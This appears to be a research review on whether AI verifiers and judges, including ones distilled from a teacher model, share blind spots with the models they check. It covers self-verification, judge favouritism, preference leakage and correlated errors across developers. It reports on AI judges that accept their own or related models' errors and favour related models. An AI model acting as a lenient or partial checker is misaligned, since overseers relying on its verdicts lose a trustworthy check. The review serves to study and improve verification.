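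A bad prompt or an unfamiliar kind of input could raise false acceptance in all twelve rows. Repeating the measurement with several prompts, and with inputs in the format used for training, would test for this. If T's student catches the errors when asked differently, it already had the ability to catch them. T should get the same prompts, because the wording of a question may also have caused a blind spot in T's training judgments.

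The controls are trained on gold labels, which are usually plain verdicts, whereas a teacher also writes critiques. A difference between T's students and the controls could therefore come from the critiques instead of T's mistakes. Training a second set of students on T's verdicts alone would remove this confound. The base models may also have seen text by T or U before the experiment, so even the controls may not be entirely free of the teachers' influence.

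Comparing miss rates requires a fairly large test set. If a class has 200 errors, a miss rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 5 points if the misses are independent. A gap of 10 points would be barely detectable, and variation between training runs would make it harder to detect.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Liu and colleagues varied the teacher but used the same small judge throughout, so their experiment isolates the teacher's influence but not the effect of size. Agarwal and colleagues came much closer. They also varied the student's size and trained controls without a teacher, but their classifiers sorted particle data.

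Swapping one teacher for another also changes many other things at once, such as writing style and general accuracy. A narrower experiment would correct T's judgments on one class of error and keep the rest. In a similar experiment on refusals, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts but set by hand the twelve about capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had known and not trained on when all twelve answers were marked correct, and 90% when all twelve were marked wrong. Its overall refusal rate hardly changed.

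In a stricter version of the experiment, rejecting four of the twelve answers instead of none raised refusals from 31% to 85% for Llama, but only from 15% to 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. The same few verdicts thus affected two models of similar size very differently. The equivalent test for a distilled verifier would be to correct T's verdicts and critiques on unproved steps, retrain the student, and count how many such steps it still accepts.

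## Do a generator and a verifier of common lineage fail together?

Developers often use a verifier distilled from a large model to check the work of that same model or its relatives. If related models overlook each other's mistakes, the verifier will do worst on the work it is meant to check. The main experiments on common lineage use general-purpose models prompted to check or judge, so they provide only indirect evidence about distilled verifiers.

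These experiments also measure different things. Some measure missed errors by counting how many answers known to be wrong the verifier accepts. Others measure favouritism, which is a judge's tendency to rate related models higher than they deserve, whether or not it misses their mistakes.

### Checking yourself, your family and strangers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that verifiers missed. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks in mathematics, logic puzzles, general knowledge and science. The models both solved problems and checked solutions without seeing the right answers. The main results come from 21 models in four families, labelled Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek in the study.

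To compare pairs of models, Lu and colleagues defined verifier gain. Suppose a system keeps drawing new answers from the solver until the verifier accepts one. In the long run, the share of its final answers that are right equals the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The gain is the improvement over using the solver alone:

gain = precision − solver accuracy.

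If the solver is right with probability a, and the verifier accepts a share r of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

precision = ar / (ar + (1 − a)f).

For example, take a solver that is right 60% of the time and a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Precision is 77%, so the gain is 17 points. If the verifier accepts 80% of wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 3 points, and at 90% it is zero. Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem, and its predictions closely matched the actual improvements.

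Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of other families. Models that were more accurate solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Verifier gain exaggerates this contrast, because a solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. A strong model can therefore gain little by checking its own answers, but it can add a lot by checking those of weaker models from other families. The false acceptance rate measures shared failure more directly.

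### Why stronger solvers pass more of their own errors

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's. If so, a further check by the same model would catch few additional errors.

A calculation shows how this raises the false acceptance rate. Suppose a model makes 60 careless slips and 40 mistakes that come from false beliefs, and that any check by this model catches 90% of the slips and 10% of the false beliefs. If it checks its work only at the end, it accepts 6 slips and 36 false beliefs, or 42% of its errors. Now suppose it also removes 90% of the slips while solving, so that 6 slips and 40 false beliefs reach the final check. That check accepts about 37 of these 46 errors, or 80%.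 The rate rises because most of the remaining errors are false beliefs, which the model usually misses, even though it is as good as before at catching each kind of error.

The errors that survive may also be hard for every model, in which case lineage matters little. The comparison across families does not rule this out, because a stronger model checking its own answers is also a stronger solver, and its remaining errors are likely to be harder. When it checks answers from other families, the solvers stay roughly the same.

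A second analysis compared the solver's and verifier's own solutions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. It covered 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. Difficulty could again explain part of this. Two accurate models write similar solutions partly because both are right, and the few errors they make tend to be hard to detect.

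Another version of the analysis handles that problem better. It takes the probability each verifier assigned to a solver's text and subtracts that solver's average across all verifiers, which largely removes differences between solvers. Verifiers that assigned higher probability to a solver's text still accepted more of that solver's wrong answers. But this version does not remove differences in leniency between verifiers, so a verifier that assigns high probability to all text and accepts nearly every answer could produce the same pattern.

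The study also counts some related models as unrelated. Its four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so they share an ancestor with the Qwen2.5 models they check. If common lineage matters, counting these pairs as unrelated makes the difference between related and unrelated pairs look smaller than it is.

The DeepSeek group is also the study's closest example of two students of one teacher checking each other. Gains within the group were smaller than across families, and the larger students tended to accept more of each other's wrong answers. But distillation trained these students to solve problems, not to judge solutions, and they also share a family of base models, so either the shared teacher or the shared base family could be responsible.

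### One wrong answer, six verifiers

Researchers can give the same wrong answers to several verifiers to separate the effect of a link between two models from the effects of verifier leniency and question difficulty. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with an audit called VeriMap. It covered six small vision-language models and five sets of questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on.

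Each of the six models answered the questions, then checked its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The models may have been lenient in general, so Jin and colleagues had every model judge the wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

They fitted a regression to the verdicts, which in simplified form is

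log-odds of acceptance = verifier's leniency + how convincing the generator's errors are + own-error effect,

with further terms for the dataset and the question. The last term applies only when verifier and generator are the same model. It was clearly positive for all six:

| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors |
|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 |
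| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds of acceptance, p/(1 − p). If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, its odds of acceptance are 1.5. It would then accept 78% of its own errors at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% at a ratio of 8.53.

This audit is the best evidence that a generator and verifier can fail together for reasons beyond leniency and difficulty. However, it tests whether a model accepts its own errors and doesn't estimate a separate effect for related models. It counts some related models as "other" models, such as Gemma-4 and MedGemma, which both come from Google's Gemma line. If related models are also prone to accepting each other's errors, the odds ratios understate the effect of lineage.

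### Shared errors or a liking for one's own answers

The models might accept their own answers more readily, whether right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the gap was 10.5 points. The difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0) is specific to errors.

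More than half of the effect on wrong answers therefore also appears on correct ones. The part specific to errors varied widely, from 26 points for Gemma-4 to −7 for Phi-4, and its interval was entirely above zero for only three of the six models.

However, a verifier that accepts its own correct answers more often than other models' need not prefer its own style. A model that answered a question correctly will probably reach the same answer when it checks, and so accept it. Other models' correct answers include some to questions the verifier would get wrong, and it may reject those. If checking amounts to solving the question again, a verifier will accept more of its own answers than of other models', whether they are correct or incorrect.

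A further experiment supports this account. Models again answered 1,503 questions they had got wrong, without seeing their first answers. The new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 76% of cases, and was correct in only 8%.

Consistent with this pattern, Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions of fact. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid without solving the puzzle, but checking a fact requires the knowledge that the solver lacked.

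### MirageCheck

If verification fails because the model repeats its own solution, a different kind of check might help even with the same model. Jin and colleagues built one called MirageCheck, which re-examines the answers that an ordinary check accepts:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer. It then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image, such as where a certain structure lies.
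2. In a new conversation, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. The model receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and picks the one that the observation supports. If it picks the rival, the system withdraws the acceptance.

MirageCheck reduced the false acceptance rate from 71% with an ordinary check to 45% in one of the paper's two tables of averages, and from 73% to 40% in the other. The best competing method asked the model to describe the image before showing it the proposed answer. MirageCheck beat that method by 15 or 19 points, depending on the table.

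Part of this comes from rejecting more answers, both correct and wrong. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose only from about 55% to 60%. Guessing scores 50%. Together these figures imply that the share of correct answers rejected roughly doubled, from under 20% to over 35%. But strictness alone does not explain the result. On one dataset, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while randomly changing the same number of acceptances to rejections lowered it to 55.3%.

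The method needs about nine model calls per answer. Its success shows that the models could detect some of their own errors when the check forced them to examine the deciding detail. A generator and verifier can therefore fail together on an error that the model is able to detect.

### The same error in someone else's message

A model may also overlook an error because of where it appears in the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The study measures missed errors with

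blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply / share corrected in the user's message).

Language models often fail to correct errors in their own replies that they can correct in a user's message. The rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special reasoning training. On school mathematics problems, for instance, the models reached the right answer in 88% of cases when the error was in the user's message but in 18% when it was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

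GPT-4.1 wrote the errors in the school mathematics problems, and this comparison changed only their position in the conversation, so it does not test the effect of lineage. A separate verifier reads the answer as external input, so the 64.5% figure does not apply to it.

A smaller test in the same study is more relevant. Tsui gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters their own errors, placed in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. This resembles the 8% in the medical experiment, possibly for the same reason: a model that got a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again. But the test did not include comparable errors from other models, and a model could have noticed the error without finding the right answer.

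In the same study, two Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which contains many corrections, had a blind spot 84.1% smaller on average than the corresponding ordinary Llama models. Distillation can evidently pass on a teacher's self-correction as well as its mistakes.

### Comparisons that change more than lineage

Two recent comparisons of self-checking with outside checking seem to support a lineage effect, but each result has another possible explanation. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on seven benchmarks and with two generators, choosing an answer by agreement among several models beat having the generator verify its own candidates. The winning method used more models and compared answers instead of verifying them, so it could have won even if the outside models were just as prone to the generator's errors.

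In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), about 25% of the faults that models reported in their own output were real, compared with 28% of those that other models reported, so the outside reviewers were hardly more precise. The outside reviewers labeled 70% of the real faults they reported critical or major, compared with 55% for models reviewing themselves. But they also gave those labels to 55% of their false alarms, compared with 28% for self-reviewers, so they may just use stronger labels. These figures cover only the faults that reviewers reported, so they don't show how many errors either group missed.

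### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues used their CAPA measure to study favouritism. Nine judges marked free-text answers by up to 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing a reference answer. The researchers computed the similarity between each judge and each model from multiple-choice versions of the questions.

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B was only 41% accurate, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B.

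Accurate models tend to be more similar to a capable judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for all of them. It was 0.60 to 0.65 for the four judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the size developers often choose for a verifier. At equal accuracy, a model whose CAPA with the judge was 0.1 higher scored about 4 to 12 points higher.

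This is favouritism, not a count of missed errors, because the score mixes right and wrong answers. With the same symbols as before, a judge's average score for a model is

ar + (1 − a)f.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The model's score, the share of its answers the judge accepts, is 65%. An equally accurate model that is more similar to the judge might score 70%. This would reflect a shared blind spot if the judge accepted 50% of that model's wrong answers, but not if it still accepted 40% of them and accepted all the right ones.

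The control for accuracy is also imperfect. Goel and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, but the judged answers included reasoning. Some models gain more from reasoning than others, so their answers may have deserved better scores than their measured accuracy suggests. If those models were also similar to the judges, their higher scores would look like favouritism.

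### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues, who distinguished the three kinds of lineage, tested whether judges favour their own students. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA-3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of the same small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other in pairs.

For each student, let w be the share of comparisons that its own teacher awards it and v the share that the other student's teacher awards it. The preference leakage score is the average over the two students of

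(w − v) / (w + v).

If each teacher awards its own student 62% of the comparisons, the other teacher awards that student 38%, and the score is 24%. With students built on Mistral-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%. The researchers then varied the tie between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Tie between judge and writer of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
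| Writer trained on the judge's outputs, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's outputs, different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Favouritism seems to fade as the relation becomes more distant. But all five rows use the same pair of students, and changing the judge may itself affect the score. The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, are older and weaker. A less reliable judge picks winners more nearly at random, which also pushes the score towards zero.

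GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 showed almost no effect as a pair, with scores of −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for students built on Qwen2.5-14B. The pairs that included Gemini scored between 16.4% and 27.9%. Leaving ties aside, one student's win is the other's loss, so the w − v in the formula is the same for both students. It measures how far the two judges disagree about one pair of students and cannot show which judge is partial. The same pattern of scores would appear if Gemini alone favoured its own students and the other two judges were neutral, or if GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 tended to prefer the same answers. The results therefore do not establish that every judge favours its own students.

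Much of the effect comes from how the answers are written. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% in a version of the test with a newer Gemini judge. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions, where a verifier's misses are easiest to define. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers.

One part of the study comes closer to measuring missed errors because people supplied the gold labels. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, one of which came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. It wrongly chose its student's answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly chose the other one. But a wrong choice can reflect taste as well as a missed mistake, so this too is mainly evidence of favouritism.

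### From related models to a distilled verifier

Suppose a verifier D, trained on the judgments of a teacher T, checks T's work. The medical audit suggests that T would accept too many of its own errors. Whether D would do the same depends on why T accepts them.

If T solves each question again and repeats its mistake, D will share the failure only if D tends to make the same mistake. D usually starts from a different base model and learns from T's verdicts on other questions, so its mistakes may be different. In that case, D could catch errors that T would miss every time.

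If the errors T misses depend on their class, D can learn that pattern from T's verdicts. Suppose T is the earlier teacher, which passes 10% of class A errors and 90% of class B errors, and D is the student that catches all class A errors and no class B errors. T removes most class A errors while solving, so suppose also that 70% of its remaining errors are in class B, compared with 30% for an unrelated generator. T then accepts 66% of its own errors and 34% of the other generator's, while D accepts 70% and 30%. D's bias toward T's errors is therefore at least as large as T's own, even though D cannot tell which model produced them.

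To learn the blind spot from T, D needs training data that includes class B errors T approved. Developers often collect flawed work from weaker models. These models may make few class B errors, which would give D less opportunity to learn the blind spot. D's base model is another possible tie, as with the "DeepSeek" students built on Qwen.

The evidence on favouritism has a different gap, because in the experiments by Li and colleagues a teacher judged its students or their descendants, whereas here a student judges its teacher. Liu and colleagues did have GPT-4's student judge its teacher, but GPT-4's bad answers were deliberately bad, so they may not resemble its unintentional errors.

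The missing step is to measure how often D accepts T's natural errors, compared with a control verifier that has the same base model but a different teacher. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that a test of shared failure must use the generator's own errors, because errors from another source have a different distribution. It also reports that there is no known measurement, on a real generator and verifier, of how strongly failures are correlated across a series of checks.

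Such a test also needs errors from a second, unrelated generator. Suppose D accepts 70% of T's errors and 45% of the other generator's, while the control accepts 60% and 50%. The control's gap of 10 points suggests T's errors are harder to spot in general. D's gap is 25 points, and the extra 15 would be evidence that learning from T made D worse at catching T's errors.

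## Is a verifier from another developer independent?

A developer who worries that a verifier shares its teacher's blind spots can get a second verifier or a different teacher from another company. This works only if the companies' models make different mistakes. If models from every major company accept proofs that rely on an unproved statement, a student will learn to accept such proofs whichever model teaches it, and a second verifier from another company will accept them too.

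Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models that answer questions or act as judges, so it applies more directly to possible teachers than to distilled students.

### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mainly on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

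On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average pair agreed on 42.3% of shared errors, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

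A regression estimates how much of this is associated with a shared company or architecture. On the Hugging Face questions, two typical models from different companies and with different architectures agreed on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, so a pair that shared both would agree on about 54%. A pair that shared neither would still have about two-thirds of that pair's excess over chance, or 27 points compared with about 41. On Helm, where the regression did not include architecture, sharing a company added only 2.2 points to a base of 60.2%.

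Company names can also hide a connection between models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A distilled verifier's name can mislead in a similar way, since a Qwen critic taught by Claude has Alibaba's model name but learned its verdicts from Anthropic's model.

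Agreement on wrong answers matters most for a verifier that checks by solving the question itself. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors on four-option questions, and the verifier gets 50 of those questions wrong. If it chooses the generator's wrong option in 60% of those 50 cases, it accepts 30 of the errors. If it chose among the three wrong options at random, it would accept about 17.

Kim and colleagues imitated this kind of judge by using one strong model's answers as the key for marking every other model. On HELM, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

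### Better models make more similar mistakes

More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression implies that two unrelated models, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss, compared with 60% for two models of average accuracy. That difference is more than six times the effect of sharing a company. On the Hugging Face questions, the difference was only about 5 percentage points, slightly less than the effect of either tie.

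Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which adjusts for model accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Both studies used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so neither independently confirms the other.

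If this trend holds for verifiers, a developer who upgrades a second verifier will catch more errors overall, but the two verifiers will share more of the misses that remain.

### Two panels of judges

The nine judges that Kohli tested, worth about 2.2 effective votes, came from seven families. OpenAI and Meta supplied two judges each, which allows a rough comparison. The errors of the two OpenAI judges had a correlation of 0.437 and those of the two Meta judges 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. The three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines:

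- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603)
- GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588)
- Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564)

Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven of the nine judges. Together they were worth 1.93 votes, slightly fewer than the average of 2.09 for a group of seven. Kohli attributes this to the best judges' errors being concentrated on the same hard items.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. In a simulation, nine independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

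Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, built a larger panel at Amazon to check labels for product data. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a stated value, such as the colour silver, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Seven models from seven companies each worked with three different prompts, which made 21 judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the formula for effective votes gives

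21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 21 / 8.2 ≈ 2.6.

The average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But each family contributed only one model, so 0.53 is the correlation between a model and itself under a different prompt. The gap therefore measures the gain from changing the model instead of the prompt. It probably overstates the gain from switching to another developer's model instead of to a different model in the same family.

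With one prompt per model, the panel would have seven judges, worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.34) ≈ 2.3 independent votes. The other 14 judges add only about 0.3 votes. Adding judges from more companies would not help much either, because at a correlation of 0.34 any number of judges is worth at most 1/0.34, or about 2.9 votes.

This panel did beat its best member, with 95.2% accuracy against 92.1%. Three judges from three companies averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. These figures somewhat overstate the panel's accuracy, because its own votes helped decide which labels counted as right.

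### When every model is wrong

Effective votes depend on correlations between pairs, which do not determine how often a whole panel fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with two imaginary pools of three models:

| Models wrong on a question | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% of questions | 0% |
| One | 0% | 75% |
| Two | 75% | 0% |
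| All three | 0% | 25% |

In both pools, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, so each pool counts as three full votes. But in the first pool at least one model is right on every question, while in the second all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Let β be the share of questions on which every model is wrong. Any scheme that returns one model's answer, such as a majority vote or a router that picks a model for each question, is wrong on all of these questions, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. A scheme that writes a new answer can exceed this limit.

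Chen measured β with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Test | Models | Questions all models got wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 92.1% |
| Graduate science (GPQA), multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 100% |
| Graduate science (GPQA), free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 87.3% |

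All 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, so the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high as predicted (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, so a perfect way of choosing among the models could add at most 11.2 points.

The two science rows show how much the format matters. When Chen removed the answer options, common failures appeared on questions where there had been none. When 52 models choose between a few options, some are likely to pick the right one by luck. A yes-or-no verdict is even easier to guess, so a large panel of verifiers may nearly always include one that rejects a flawed proof, even if none has found the flaw.

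Chen's models solved problems rather than checking solutions, and a verifier can sometimes spot a mistake in a solution to a problem it could not solve. For verifiers, the figure to measure is the share of flawed outputs that every panel member accepts, because no voting rule can reject those outputs. Rejecting an output whenever any member objects would catch every other flawed output, but it would also reject correct outputs more often.

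### Why unrelated models might err alike

Companies train their models on much of the same public web text, so a common misconception can enter all of them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a comparison of four model families' knowledge of writing systems, reports that all four erred in the same direction on the same features. The paper attributes this to web text, on the grounds that the families differ in essentially every other respect. But modern language models also have broadly similar designs and training methods, and some learn from text that other models wrote, so the shared errors could have other causes.

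Models may also inherit errors from a rival's outputs, as the small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could have done. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to keep distillation from distorting their trend, but this does not rule out distillation between companies. The near-identical pair on Helm suggests that such links may exist without being publicly known. It is unknown how much of the correlation they explain.

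A third possibility is that companies test their models on the same benchmarks and fix the errors they find. The remaining errors would then be ones the benchmarks miss, much as Knight and Leveson suggested that testing removes unusual software faults and leaves the common ones. This would help explain why more accurate models are more alike.

In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to drive the trend they report. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute to it. Goel and colleagues also suggest that switching to the Mamba architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors distinctive.

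*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares large language models with RoBERTa, a small, older model that learned the task from labelled examples. The large models tended to misclassify the same documents, while RoBERTa made different predictions. If those documents were hard for any model, RoBERTa should have struggled with them too. The paper suggests that the large models make similar errors because they learned from similar data by similar procedures. RoBERTa differs from them in size, age and training, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. It still suggests that a small model can avoid the large models' shared errors if it learns from a different source, rather than from a large model's verdicts as a distilled student does.

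Some reported correlations are also partly a result of how error is measured. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two forecasters know nothing and always give independent answers close to 50%, both will have errors near −0.5 when an event happens and near +0.5 when it does not, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated.

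### Could faulty answer keys explain the pattern?

If an answer key is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and appear to share an error. This can produce a rise in similarity with accuracy even among independent models. Suppose 3% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, and two models make independent mistakes, choosing among the wrong options at random:

| Each model's true accuracy | Same answer when both are marked wrong | CAPA |
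|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.19 |

Without the faulty keys, both rows would show 33% agreement and a CAPA of 0. Kim and colleagues took the leaderboards' keys as given, so faulty keys may account for some of the rise they found. Faulty keys may also account for some of the trend in CAPA, but they would not explain why models from the same company agree more than equally accurate models from different companies.

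Some of the questions that every model misses have such keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 27 items on which every generative model in its panel disagreed with the reference. They include mislabelled items and matters of taste, such as a choice between two correct solutions that differ only in formatting.

Models can also favor certain wrong options for reasons unrelated to the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore replaces the usual chance level of one third with one based on how often each model picks each option when it is wrong. Under this stricter standard, a comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude on science questions was not statistically significant, though it included only 12 shared errors.

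Kohli's study deals with the objection best, because each item has 100 human labels. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 22 had a "correct" label that fewer than half of the people chose, so ambiguity explains some of the shared failures. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Ten human labels per item were worth 5.79 votes on the main dataset, by an estimate that treats people as interchangeable. The judges also shared a bias, since in about half of the 51 failures they reported a contradiction where most people saw none.

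In the Amazon study, the labels may make the judges look more independent than they are. Scarinci and colleagues started with a label from the program that generated each product, and accepted it without human review if the panel's majority agreed, as it did for 88.9% of the products. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 12, all from cases where the judges had been divided. At that rate, most judges would have been wrong but counted as right on about 270 products, in addition to the panel's 630 known errors. Counting those cases as errors would probably raise the correlation.

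Chen's results are better protected against grading errors in some subjects than in others. For programming, Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, so a broken test probably doesn't explain the five common failures. The mathematics result relies on the benchmark's answer keys. If eight of the 17 common failures came from faulty keys, β would fall from 5.2% to 2.7%. Five language models graded the free-response science answers. All the tested models failed 10 questions when graded by majority vote, 19 when a correct mark required all five graders, and 3 when it required only one.

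### What a change of family buys

Suppose two verifiers each miss 30 of the same 100 errors. If they fail independently, 9 errors get past both. If their misses have correlation φ, the number is 9 + 21φ. The table applies this formula to the measured correlations. The results are a rough guide, because the correlations cover all mistakes, not only false acceptances, and Chen's come from models answering questions rather than checking answers.

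| Comparison | Correlation, related pair | Correlation, different families | Errors past both, related pair | Errors past both, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, two models from one family | 0.436 | 0.389 | 18 | 17 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks, two models from one family | 0.528 | 0.459 | 20 | 19 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro, two models from one family | 0.402 | 0.380 | 17 | 17 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, one model with two prompts | 0.53 | 0.34 | 20 | 16 |

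Replacing a related model with one from another family stops at most about one more error in 100, while a fully independent model would stop eight to eleven more. The gain may be larger on some tasks. When Kohli's judges chose the better of two answers, the gap in correlation between same-family and cross-family pairs was 0.109 instead of 0.047, which corresponds to stopping about two more errors in 100.

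Using a different model helps more. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. In the example, the lower correlation reduces the errors that get past both from about 26 to 18. A vote among three such models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. But the models need to be about equally good. Across all trios from 15 models, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member.

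The choice of partner model also matters more than which company made it. Among Kohli's judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.603 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 0.161 with Llama 4 Scout. Each pair combines models from different companies, yet at equal miss rates, about 22 errors would get past the first pair and 12 past the second. These are the highest and lowest correlations among 36 pairs on one task, so a developer would need to measure the correlation again on the work to be checked.

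These averages do not conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers help most when they check answers from another model family. A verifier may avoid a generator's particular mistakes and still miss many of the same errors as a second verifier.

Changing a student's teacher can help a great deal when the weakness is particular to the old teacher. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Qwen as the teacher, the student's score on deliberately bad answers by GPT-4 doubled. But if both teachers accept the same unproved steps, the student's blind spot will remain. A developer can test both teachers on gold-labelled examples of the relevant error class before paying for a new set of critiques.

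## What does a shared blind spot cost when checks are stacked or used for training?

If two verifiers share most of their misses, a third or fourth will probably share many of them too. A developer may still run several checks on every answer or use the verdicts to train the generator. Both practices rely on the verifiers' mistakes cancelling out, which a shared blind spot prevents.

### What five checks are worth

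Suppose a system delivers an answer only if k checks in a row accept it. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that if the checks err independently, and each accepts a share r of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, passing all k checks multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (r/f)^k. If half of the answers are right, and each check accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones, the odds start at 1 to 1 and grow by a factor of about 3.3 per check. After five checks they are about 411 to 1, so 99.8% of the delivered answers are right.

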